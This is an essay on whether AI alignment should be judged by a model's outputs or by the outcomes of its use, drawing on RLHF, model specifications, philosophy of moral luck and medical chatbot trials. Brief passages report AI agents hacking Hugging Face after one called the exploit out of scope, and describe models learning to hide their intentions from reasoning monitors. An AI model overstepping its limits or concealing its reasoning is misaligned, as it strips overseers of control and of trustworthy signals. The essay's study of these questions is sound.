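# Should AI alignment be defined over a model's outputs or over the outcomes of its use?

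## What does it mean to aim alignment at outputs or at outcomes?

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems behave as people want. Much of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can produce good answers and still leave people worse off, because outcomes also depend on who uses it, for what and in what setting. Researchers and developers disagree about whether "aligned" should describe a model's outputs or the outcomes of its use.

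For example, a man at home with a sudden, very severe headache might describe it to a chatbot. The reply lists migraine, tension and bleeding around the brain as possible causes, and adds that a headache this sudden needs emergency care. A doctor reading the reply would find nothing to correct. But the man has had migraines before, so he assumes the first cause listed is the answer and goes to lie down. This example is hypothetical, but *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that users did not consistently include a chatbot's correct suggestions in their own final answers.

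Whether the chatbot was aligned depends on the alignment target, meaning whatever people want the model to conform to. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several possible targets, including a person's literal instructions, the intentions behind them, and values. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that alignment is a relation between two things. Anyone who uses the word should therefore also say what must conform to the target. Some researchers mean behaviour that they can measure locally, while others mean a deployed system in a realistic setting. In the headache case, the local behaviour looks fine but the deployed system has failed.

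An output-level target is a standard that a model meets or fails by what it says or does, given the information it has. The reply about the headache meets any sensible standard of this kind. The information matters because the same advice can be harmless for one person and dangerous for another. For that reason, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which covers real health conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, scored responses twice, once in isolation and once against a profile built from the user's earlier conversations. Both scores are output-level because they grade the response without tracking what happened to the user afterward.

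Under an outcome-level target, a model passes or fails depending on what happens to people and institutions after they use it. The chatbot fails here, but it would have passed with the same words if the man had called an ambulance.

Many people will find that last result uncomfortable, which is the main reason for an intermediate position, the expected-outcome target. Under this target, we judge an output by the effects that were foreseeable when the model produced it. The law similarly distinguishes judging an act *ex ante*, by what was knowable beforehand, from judging it *ex post*, by what happened. Negligence law takes the *ex ante* view, and Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that assessments of alignment should do the same. By this standard, if frightened readers predictably stop at the first familiar item in the list, putting the emergency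 last is a fault in the reply, whether or not this man misreads it.

It is harder to say who must be able to foresee an outcome. Within one conversation, the model has only one person and a few lines of text to go on. The developer can look across many conversations and run trials, and once a trial documents a common misreading, that misreading is foreseeable. An expected-outcome target therefore gets stricter as evidence about outcomes accumulates, even though it never grades a model on any single outcome.

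### How developers set output-level targets

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards responses that human raters prefer. The model writes two answers to the same query and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ on query $x$:

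$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred; if one leads by two points, its chance is about 88 per cent. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes. The score depends only on the query and the answer. It doesn't reflect whether the man with the headache reached a hospital, except insofar as a rater imagined him while choosing. The score is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and it can stop matching what they want once training optimizes it heavily.

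RLHF can work with a very brief description of the alignment target. *How to specify an alignment target* (Juggins, 2025) describes three steps in building a target: a high-level idea, a detailed specification, and an encoding that a training process can use. According to Juggins, Anthropic's early RLHF work started with the idea "helpful and harmless" and skipped the detailed specification. The crowd workers who rated the answers largely determined what those two words meant in practice.

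A model specification is a developer's written account of how its models should behave. The developer can train and test models against it, and outsiders can read and criticise it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one that contains hard rules that no user or outside developer can override, defaults that they can, and an order of authority for settling conflicts between instructions. In one of its short worked examples, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model complies with the specification if it writes the plan, and violates it if it first presses the user to justify the venture ethically. Judging the model by outcomes would require knowing what happened to the company's customers.

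OpenAI writes that its goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It argues that if a company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own idea of the social good, it would be deciding what is moral for everyone. A practical reason is also that an assistant rarely has information about the user's full situation, what the user will do with the answer, or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

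Guidance on how a model should behave still covers consequences. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's equivalent document, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues mostly prefer judgement to fixed rules because rules followed rigidly can lead to poor results when they no longer serve their purpose. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when that is not in the person's interest. They want Claude to attend to a user's final goals and long-term flourishing as well as the immediate request. OpenAI moved in the same direction in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganised its guidance around five values. One is harm minimisation, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five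 Core Values* (2026).

These parts of the documents deal with expected outcomes, though the documents are about behaviour. A model that weighs the foreseeable effects and answers well has still complied, even if the man then goes to bed.

The word "outcome" also has a narrower meaning in the technical literature, which causes confusion. Researchers who train models to reason distinguish outcome rewards from process rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as one that depends only on the final answer: 1 if an automatic checker accepts it, 0 if not. A process reward adds up scores for the intermediate steps. Outcome rewards don't show which step went wrong, while process rewards give more detailed feedback but usually come from a learned model, which *VeriGate* (2026) notes can be biased or gamed. Both kinds of reward set output-level targets, because the model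 produces both the final answer and the reasoning before it. In the headache example, a chatbot trained with an outcome reward for correct diagnosis would have received the full reward.

### From model weights to effects on people

Between a trained model and a person's health lie several stages at which someone might check for alignment. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, distinguish four levels, here with the headache as the example:

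| Level | What it concerns | In the headache case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Properties that training puts into the model itself | Whether training has made the model favour caution about symptoms |
| Response | Outputs under fixed inputs | Whether the reply to a full description of the symptoms is correct |
| Interaction | Conduct over a conversation | Whether the chatbot asks about symptoms the man left out, and helps him check the answer |
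| Deployment | The whole system inside a workflow, with its policies and oversight | Whether a health service running the chatbot has a nurse follow up urgent cases |

Most current evidence, by their audit of benchmarks, sits at the response level, while claims about deployed systems need evidence from further down the table. They put the reason in a formula:

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

$B$ is deployed behaviour. $M$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training fixes. $S$ is the scaffolding around the model: its prompt, memory, search tools and interface. $C$ is the context, which covers the users, the kind of task and the oversight. (In a looser sense the interface is part of the deployment context too; in this formula it counts under $S$.)

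The argument uses the example of two imaginary clinical systems with identical weights. One passes a question about a drug interaction to the model and returns the first reply. The other requires the model to collect the patient's history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything. The systems behave differently, but no test of the weights alone could distinguish them. Evaluating $M$ is therefore enough to establish $B$ only if $S$ and $C$ stay fixed or make no difference, and neither is usually true in real deployments.

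One also cannot work out the effect of the scaffolding separately from the model and add it on. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models the same instructions to help users verify answers, and trained coders rated the transcripts from 0 to 2. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33. The test was small, with 180 transcripts across all conditions, and neither model is current, but it is enough to show that scaffolding that works on one model may do nothing for another.

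The formula ends at the system's behaviour, but whether anyone ends up better or worse off also depends on whether people trust the output and act on it. The users in $C$ therefore affect the outcome both through what they type and through what they do with the reply. Their circumstances matter too, since advice to go to hospital is less useful to someone who cannot reach one.

An effect is also a difference from what would have happened otherwise. If the man would have gone to lie down anyway, the chatbot failed to help him but did him no harm. If he would have phoned a nurse who would have sent him to hospital, the chatbot left him worse off even though its advice was correct.

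For a whole population, a simple sum brings these pieces together:

$$E = \sum_g N_g \, a_g \, \bar{e}_g$$

The sum runs over non-overlapping groups of people, $g$. $N_g$ is the number of people in the group, and $a_g$ is the share of them who adopt the model, from 0 to 1. $\bar{e}_g$ is the mean effect per adopter, compared with life without the model, in whatever unit is relevant, such as days of illness, exam marks or money. It can be negative. Multiplying the three gives the group's total effect, and adding these totals gives $E$.

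Work on outputs mainly affects the mean effect $\bar{e}_g$, and only partly determines it, since the same answers can help people who know how to check them and mislead people who do not. Who takes up a model, how much they use it and for which tasks also depend on price, access, language and trust. The share $a_g$ records only who takes up the model, while how much they use it and for what is reflected in $\bar{e}_g$. So $E$ can change a good deal while the model's answers stay the same.

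The sum is crude. It leaves out effects on people who never use the model, such as patients who wait longer because chatbots have sent healthy but worried people to the emergency department. It also treats the effect per adopter as fixed, though that effect may change as more people adopt the model. A positive total can hide losses for one group, so someone who cares about distribution will want the separate terms as well as $E$.

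### Four questions that people run together

People arguing about outputs and outcomes often switch between four questions: what "aligned" means, what to train a model on, what to measure, and who is responsible when things go wrong. An answer to one doesn't commit you to matching answers for the rest.

Großmann, for example, argues that a harmful outcome cannot by itself prove that a system was misaligned, since an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. He still wants AI's actual effects on society to be monitored continuously, and holds that those who deploy AI agents should stay accountable for what follows.

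The way a model is trained need not match the way its alignment is defined. Someone who believes that only outcomes matter could still train on outputs, because outcomes arrive late and are hard to trace to a particular reply. Conversely, training on a signal from real users does little to guarantee good outcomes. Jha and colleagues discuss recommender systems that maximise clicks, as their designers intended, while feeding addiction or polarisation. Because users click after seeing the output, such a system does learn from outcomes in a limited sense, but it learns from the wrong ones.

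Responsibility is also a separate question. Suppose a health service had built the chatbot into its own app, making the health service the deployer, the organisation that puts a developer's model into a product or workflow. If the service's designers had hidden the sentence about emergency care behind a "read more" button, the model's output would be as good as before, but most people would blame the health service. If instead the developer had known for a year that users stop at the first item on a list and had changed nothing, some of the blame would move to the developer, even though the output would still be the same.

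## Is a model misaligned if it behaves well and the result is bad?

Many alignment researchers would say no, because they define alignment by what a system is trying to do. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He called this intent alignment on the podcast AXRP (2021). Under his definition, a bad result may be evidence that a system had the wrong aim, but it does not itself make the system misaligned.

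Christiano describes a human assistant who tries their hardest to do what their employer wants. The assistant goes out to buy apples because they think the employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned because he reads "what the employer wants" *de dicto*, as a description of the assistant's aim. The assistant is trying to get whatever the employer wants, and apples are just a guess about how to do that. The phrase could also be read *de re*, in which case it would refer to the oranges, which the assistant is not trying to buy. Knowing more about the employer would make the assistant better at the job, but no more aligned.

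An aligned assistant also tries to ask questions when the employer would want it to. It weighs how much the choice of fruit matters, how sure it is and how annoying the question would be, and it can also misjudge whether to ask.

In the example of the man with the headache, the chatbot was intent-aligned if it was trying to get him to safety and misjudged how he would read a list, but not if it wrote the same reply to keep him chatting. The output and the outcome are the same in both cases, so intent alignment is separate from both, though researchers have to use outputs and outcomes as evidence for it.

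Christiano draws the line here for practical reasons. He grants that a broader definition would be defensible, but thinks it would include problems that are much less urgent and probably need different techniques. He also admits that his definition is imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI. It can't simply mean pursuing whatever objective training optimised, because natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, and most humans are not trying to have as many descendants as possible.

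Ajeya Cotra (2023) argues in *“Aligned” shouldn't be a synonym for “good”* that perfect alignment is not enough to make AI good for the world. She defines the term narrowly, to mean that AI systems won't want to deliberately disregard their designers' intent. If Google had perfectly aligned models, they would be fully motivated to raise its advertising revenue, and just as motivated to sell its customers' private information if Google asked.

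A commenter on the LessWrong post *New blog: Planned Obsolescence* quoted this example and doubted that the line between "aligned" and "good" is so clear. Google's executives want more advertising revenue, but they don't want an AI to persuade everyone to spend their lives clicking on adverts, or to manipulate the executives into approving such a plan. To avoid this, a very capable system would need to understand what is good at least as well as they do. By then, the commenter thought, its builders would have solved most of the problem of making a good AI. Another participant replied that a system that did these things would not be aligned, because Google never wanted them, and that current models already know that a request for coffee is not a request to steal it.

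The commenter is probably right that a powerful system needs a lot of moral understanding to do what people want. But the gap Cotra describes remains, because a system can understand that customers would object to the sale of their data and sell it anyway.

### Broader definitions

Several philosophers think a definition should take account of those customers. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) reject both human intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless" as alignment targets. They argue that both are incomplete as guidance for systems that many parties use in many domains, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify an AI system to the people it affects. They think the right target is a set of principles produced by a fair process.

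This view takes more people's claims into account, but it does not simply define alignment by results. A system could follow fairly chosen principles and still cause unanticipated harm. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) comes closer to an outcome-level target, describing successful alignment as calibration with the preferences, goals and needs of different parties, "evidenced by a well-functioning sociotechnical system". But good results are only evidence of alignment in this account, so a well-aligned assistant could still be used in a hospital or school that works badly for other reasons.

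LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, moves further from treating alignment as a property of a model. He asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what downsides. He draws on the economics of delegation, in which a principal hands a task to an agent. Delegation can fail even when both parties want the same thing, because one of them knows something the other does not. LaCroix concludes that an AI with a perfectly specified objective may still be misaligned, either because nobody can check its outputs or because it serves one group in ways that harm another.

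Another, simpler reason to include good results for the world in the meaning of "aligned" is to remind AI companies that their obligations go beyond making AI do what people ask. This broad meaning has some precedent, since Christiano himself once used "the alignment problem" for the task of building systems that share human values, which included working out what those values are. But the large companies have moved towards a narrower usage, and some defenders of the broad meaning concede that they have lost the argument.

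### Großmann's argument from hindsight

Großmann recognises both uses of the word but argues that the outcome-based one fails. He points out that nobody can observe an intention directly. What a user "intended" might be the explicit instruction, the broader goal behind it, the consequence they expected or an outcome they would have endorsed. After a bad outcome, an investigator can pick whichever of these makes the result unintended. The man with the headache asked for possible causes and got them. If he recovers, the chatbot did what he intended, but if he ends up in intensive care, an investigator can easily say he really wanted to know whether he was in danger. Unless someone fixes the relevant intention independently of the outcome, almost any harm can count as unintended.

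If "misaligned" just means that harm followed, calling a model misaligned is no longer a claim that anyone can test. Engineers investigating a failure want to know whether the cause was the system's aims, a broken sensor or a careless user. The word would apply in all three cases, so it wouldn't explain the failure.

Großmann's last step is to imagine an AI system that invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. People could reasonably have called the system aligned, given what they knew and intended at the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe social harm, a purely *ex post* standard could make the system misaligned in retrospect. The standard sets no date at which the verdict becomes final, so decades of later benefits might reverse it again.

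He wants assessors to fix the target in advance and then ask whether the system met it. He mentions a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR classified the incident as misalignment. One agent stated that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and then argued for carrying on. This would have been a departure from a known target even if the hack had done no damage.

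The same difficulty arises with immediate effects. An example from an online discussion is an AI that decides which track each train takes and can detect the trains but not anything else on the tracks. If results determine alignment, then whether this AI is aligned depends partly on conditions it can't detect. The same software making the same decision would be aligned when the track is clear and misaligned when someone has wandered onto it.

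Critics in that discussion objected to defining alignment as whatever makes it a good idea to turn an AI on. The definition's defender answered that whether this is a good idea depends on what the designers know at the time, not on what happens afterwards. This is a good answer. If people walk on that line about once a month, the designers can find that out, so installing a system that cannot detect them is a bad idea even if the first month passes without an accident.

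### Do expected outcomes escape the argument?

The defender's reply amounts to an expected-outcome target. In symbols, the value of an output $y$ is

$$V(y \mid I) = \sum_o P(o \mid y, I)\, u(o)$$

Here $I$ is the information available when the system produces the output, $o$ ranges over what might happen up to a chosen date, $P$ is the probability of each possibility, and $u$ measures how good it would be. An *ex post* standard uses only the value of $u$ for what actually happened.

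Most of Großmann's argument does not apply to this version. If an evaluator writes down $I$, $u$ and the cut-off date beforehand, nobody can choose a convenient intention later. The forecasts are also testable. If a developer predicts that 2 per cent of readers will misunderstand a reply and a trial finds that 30 per cent do, the prediction was wrong, although no single misunderstanding could have shown this. The verdict on the Transformer does not change, because nobody in 2000 could have foreseen what people would build with it.

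Another of his objections does apply. Judging by consequences requires an accurate enough model of the world, which he considers practically infeasible in open environments. In his example, an AI helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. The work looks harmless, but a new pathogen later emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, which makes the same capability dangerous. An expected-outcome target can handle this case, since the AI isn't at fault for a pathogen that no one could have foreseen. Cases where someone could have found out more with some effort are harder, because the target then needs a rule for how much effort is enough.

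He also points out that AI may change the values by which people judge it. People who use chatbots for years may come to accept machine decisions that they would object to today. Fixing $u$ in advance prevents anyone from choosing it to suit the results, but the test then relies on values that people may have abandoned by the time the results come in.

Negligence law has had to answer the question about effort. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden $B$ is smaller than the probability $P$ of the harm times the size $L$ of the loss:

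$$B < P \times L$$

All three are quantities that a careful person could estimate beforehand.

Hand's rule helps with a case that alignment researchers have been arguing about, the MCAS software on Boeing's 737 MAX. MCAS tilted the aircraft's nose down when the nose appeared to be too high. On two flights, false sensor readings caused MCAS to force the nose down repeatedly, and pilots without proper training on the system could not stop it. More than 300 people died. The post *A Real-Life Example of an Aligned System Killing Hundreds of People* (2026) argues that MCAS was aligned because it did what its designers intended given the data it received.

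This is a poor example of intent alignment, because MCAS could not represent anyone's wishes, and Christiano notes that it becomes hard to talk about alignment at all when a system has very low capabilities. It is a much better example of foreseeable harm. Every aircraft designer knows that sensors fail, yet MCAS acted on one sensor at a time although the aircraft carried two. Comparing them would have been a small burden relative to the expected loss of life, so the design fails Hand's test even without hindsight.

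However, people are bad at ignoring hindsight. Großmann cites Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) for the legal standard, but the study also suggests that the standard is hard to apply. Kamin and Rachlinski asked people about a city's precautions against a flood. About three quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify further precautions. Most of those who learned that the flood had happened thought the city was negligent for not taking them. So people can stretch "foreseeable" after the fact, much as they can stretch "unintended". An expected-outcome target is therefore only as reliable as the record of what people predicted before release.

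### Luck, blame and rightness

Großmann's comparison with negligence law is also incomplete. A claimant normally has to show actual harm to win damages, so a careless driver who hits nobody normally owes no damages.

Philosophers call this kind of dependence on chance moral luck. In his essay *Moral Luck* (1979), Thomas Nagel describes a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked and kills a child who runs into the road. If no child had appeared, he would have been just as careless but would have had much less to blame himself for. Nagel saw a real conflict between the belief that people are responsible only for what they control and the ordinary practice of judging them by results. In his book *Moral Luck* (1981), Bernard Williams adds that even a driver who did nothing wrong will feel a regret that a bystander does not, and that we would think it odd if he moved on too easily.

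*Ex post* judgements matter for apology and compensation, so it would be too hasty to dismiss them as a mistake. But a developer deciding whether to keep a model in service mostly wants to know how it will do with the next hundred thousand people, and the luck in any one case doesn't help predict that.

Someone could still define alignment by actual results without tying the definition to blame. G. E. Moore treated right action this way in *Ethics* (1912). He argued that whether an act is right depends on its actual consequences, and that a person may deserve blame for choosing an act that turns out to be right. Philosophers now usually call this objective rightness and contrast it with subjective rightness, which depends on what the person believed or had evidence for. By analogy, a model could be "objectively misaligned" through bad luck, with no fault in the model or its makers.

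The position is consistent, but it gives poor guidance. Frank Jackson showed why in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection* (1991). A doctor is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will almost certainly relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but she cannot tell which. Suppose, for illustration, that a cure is worth 10, relief 8 and death −1,000. Drug A then has an expected value of about 8, while B and C each have an expected value of $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-1000) = -495$. She should obviously prescribe A, yet she knows that A does not have the best actual outcome, because one of the other drugs would have cured him.

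A medical chatbot in her position should also recommend A, and a definition that called it misaligned for doing so would be useless to developers. Over many such patients, A would also give better results on average. Outcomes across many cases can therefore be a good guide to whether a model meets an expected-outcome target, even though a single outcome can mislead.

### Harmful products that count as aligned

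*Ex post* definitions may be unfair to developers, but narrow ones can be too generous to them. Under a narrow definition, a company could build a model that sells its customers' data on request and truthfully call it aligned. Cotra separates "aligned" from "good" so that nobody is reassured by the word in such a case. This works for people who know her definition, but a customer or legislator who reads "aligned" in a press release will probably take it to mean "good".

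*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) uses the term "alignment-washing" for alignment processes that create a false sense of ethical compliance. According to the paper, hardly anyone scrutinises how raters choose between conflicting principles. A company can then point to an admirable list of principles that had less influence on the model than they appear to have had.

Regulation can have a similar problem. Jha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" and calls for evaluations with appropriate tools, but does not distinguish between the things alignment might mean. They worry that an auditor could test whether a model can copy itself to other computers when the people who commissioned the audit cared about demographic bias.

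The table shows how three definitions classify the cases so far. It assumes that each AI is trying to do what its operator wants, and that the two outcome standards count everyone's interests.

| Case | Intent alignment | Expected outcomes | *Ex post* outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges | Aligned | Depends on whether asking first was worth the trouble | Misaligned |
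| A switching AI sends a train towards a person it cannot detect | Aligned | Depends on how often people walk on the line | Misaligned |
| An AI invents the Transformer in 2000 | Aligned | Aligned | Depends on the date of the verdict |
| Google's AI sells customers' data on request | Aligned with Google | Misaligned | Misaligned if customers come to harm |

The assumption about everyone's interests matters a great deal in the last row. The sale could pass an outcome standard that counted only Google's interests, but it would break a simple output-level rule against disclosing private data without consent. So the worry about harmful products that pass as aligned is mainly a reason to ask whose interests the target includes, and a weaker reason to prefer outcomes to outputs.

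### When one kind of alignment sets back another

Disagreement over the word "alignment" matters more if the kinds of work it describes can conflict. Grietzer (2024), in an essay inspired by Jha's writings, listed six problems that people call "the alignment problem", ranging from preventing a takeover by AI agents to securing good long-term outcomes for society. Jha and colleagues later reduced the list to three concepts and argued that progress on one can damage another.

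The first concept is task reliability, under which a system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want. Under social judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable social trends in the context where people deploy it. Takeover avoidance is about future systems that might pursue harmful objectives and escape human control.

The main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. Reducing it benefits society by reducing misinformation, but it also makes a system more competent, so a researcher who fears a takeover may object unless specific countermeasures come with it. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, raises a similar conflict. Better access to facts would help a model challenge a user's mistaken theory, but it might also make the model more aware of its own situation, which a scheming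 system could exploit. It could also give developers more power to override what users believe.

Training for acceptable outputs can backfire too. If developers train a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable, it may learn to hide its intentions while the undesirable behaviour continues. The training would look successful to someone who judged only the text, but it would have removed a way of detecting warning signs of a takeover.

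Jha and colleagues concede that some work, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, serves several concepts at once, but they hold that no single ideal can unify the three concepts, since some interventions help one and harm another. That does not follow. A heavier car may be safer and slower, and "a good car" can still cover both safety and speed if someone is willing to weigh them against each other. A broad definition of alignment could work the same way, though it would have to include how much each concept counts.

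They are more persuasive about the source of the disagreement. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority must mostly think it unlikely. Part of the disagreement over what "aligned" should mean is therefore about forecasts, which no definition can settle. Their examples show that conflicts are possible, but not how large or common they are. They suggest measuring this, for instance by checking how often work that reduces hallucination also increases the capabilities a model would need for scheming.

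## What happens to good outputs when people use them?

The choice between output-level and outcome-level targets would hardly matter if good outputs reliably led to good outcomes. Several large trials have compared output quality with outcomes, mostly in medicine and personal advice. In most of them, people gained less than the quality of the outputs would suggest. The benefit disappeared at different points in different trials, which affects whether an output-level or an outcome-level target would have detected the problem.

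### How correct advice fails to reach people

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine having a medical problem at home. In one of the ten scenarios, a student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led them to that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions without seeing the first three doctors' answers.

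Each participant received one of three language models at random (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or joined a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
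|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models in conversation with participants | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model | Not reported |
| Final answers of participants with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The models mentioned relevant conditions less often in conversation than when they were given the whole scenario, and participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The control group, which had no model, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used one. There was no clear difference between the two groups on the course of action.

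The scoring explains part of the second loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so longer lists had an advantage. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, while participants listed 1.33. But the control group was scored the same way and still did better. Participants were also poor at choosing among the suggestions. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34 per cent were correct, compared with only 39 per cent of those participants listed.

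The models' advice was itself imperfect. On their own, they chose the right course of action only 56.3 per cent of the time, and that choice matters more to a patient than the name of the condition.

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of these participants gave more later. One person with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

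The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a correct suggestion first, then added wrong ones as the user gave more details. In another, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. Two participants described a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar terms. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care.

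A doctor would have asked about that, so the first loss is partly a failure of outputs. Testers could catch it with an output-level target if they used the incomplete messages that real people write and checked whether the model asked for what was missing. The second loss is harder to catch this way, because a transcript can contain the right answer and the problem only appears when testers ask users what they concluded.

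Even this study did not measure health outcomes, because none of its participants were ill. Fear might make real patients describe their symptoms more carefully, or make them panic.

### Why the usual tests missed the problem

Developers commonly test medical knowledge with MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 of its questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60 per cent that a human needs to pass, but a model's score on a topic was a poor predictor of how well people did with its help. In several cases a model scored over 80 per cent on the exam questions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the matching scenario right.

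This is not very surprising, because an exam question already contains the important findings and the possible answers. The model never has to draw out a missing symptom, and no layperson has to decide which of its suggestions to believe.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and told it to use plain language and pretend to have no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more than the human participants, even though a test with a conversation should be more realistic than a test without one.

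A simulation that overestimates average accuracy could still be useful if it showed which scenarios were difficult. To check this, the researchers fitted a line predicting human accuracy from simulated accuracy across scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that human accuracy rose point for point with simulated accuracy. For the course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so simulated accuracy did not help predict human accuracy.

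The simulated patients were also too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never. Real people vary much more. One participant withheld symptoms to test the model's suggestions, and another trusted a model because "the AI seemed pretty confident". A language model given the full scenario probably reports the symptoms too well to stand in for people like these.

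All three models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. But the older models' answers already included a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of direct tests, so a lack of medical knowledge was not the main limit on their users' results. Newer models would have to help mostly through better questions and advice that is easier to act on. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users.

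### Giving the advice to clinicians instead

Professionals know which symptoms matter, so a model that advises them should avoid many of these problems. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built such a tool, called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. As the officer fills in the patient's record, GPT-4o checks it in the background. A green tick means no concerns and a yellow bell means moderate ones. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can still ignore the advice.

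*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The reduction in diagnostic errors amounts to about one fewer for every 18 visits.

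The patients did not report a clear benefit. About a week after the visit, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and about 60 per cent of patients never answered the follow-up call. The physicians who rated the records agreed only moderately with one another. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

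Clinicians ignored many of the alerts at first. In the control group the tool ran silently, so the researchers could measure the share of visits that would have ended with a red alert unresolved. At the start this share was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, so showing the alerts to clinicians made almost no difference. Penda then began coaching its staff and telling them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20 per cent among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40 per cent in the control group.

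The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4 per cent in the first month, which may have been chance, to 13 per cent afterwards. Penda also made the tool faster and revised its instructions during that month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. Still, much of the tool's value depended on factors outside the model. In the first weeks, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts.

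The study also shows how judging a system by outcomes alone can mislead. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek further care elsewhere than patients who received only appropriate ones (7.9 against 12.3 per cent). Korom and colleagues suspect that the first group were content because they had got the medicine they wanted. A developer who counted it as a success when patients did not seek care elsewhere would have rewarded bad prescribing.

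### Did the patients do better?

A smaller but more rigorous trial of the same tool began a few days after that study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which still used GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as the patient coming back with the same problem, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

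The clinicians' work improved again. Expert reviewers were more likely to approve of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the notes when the clinician had used the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 per cent).

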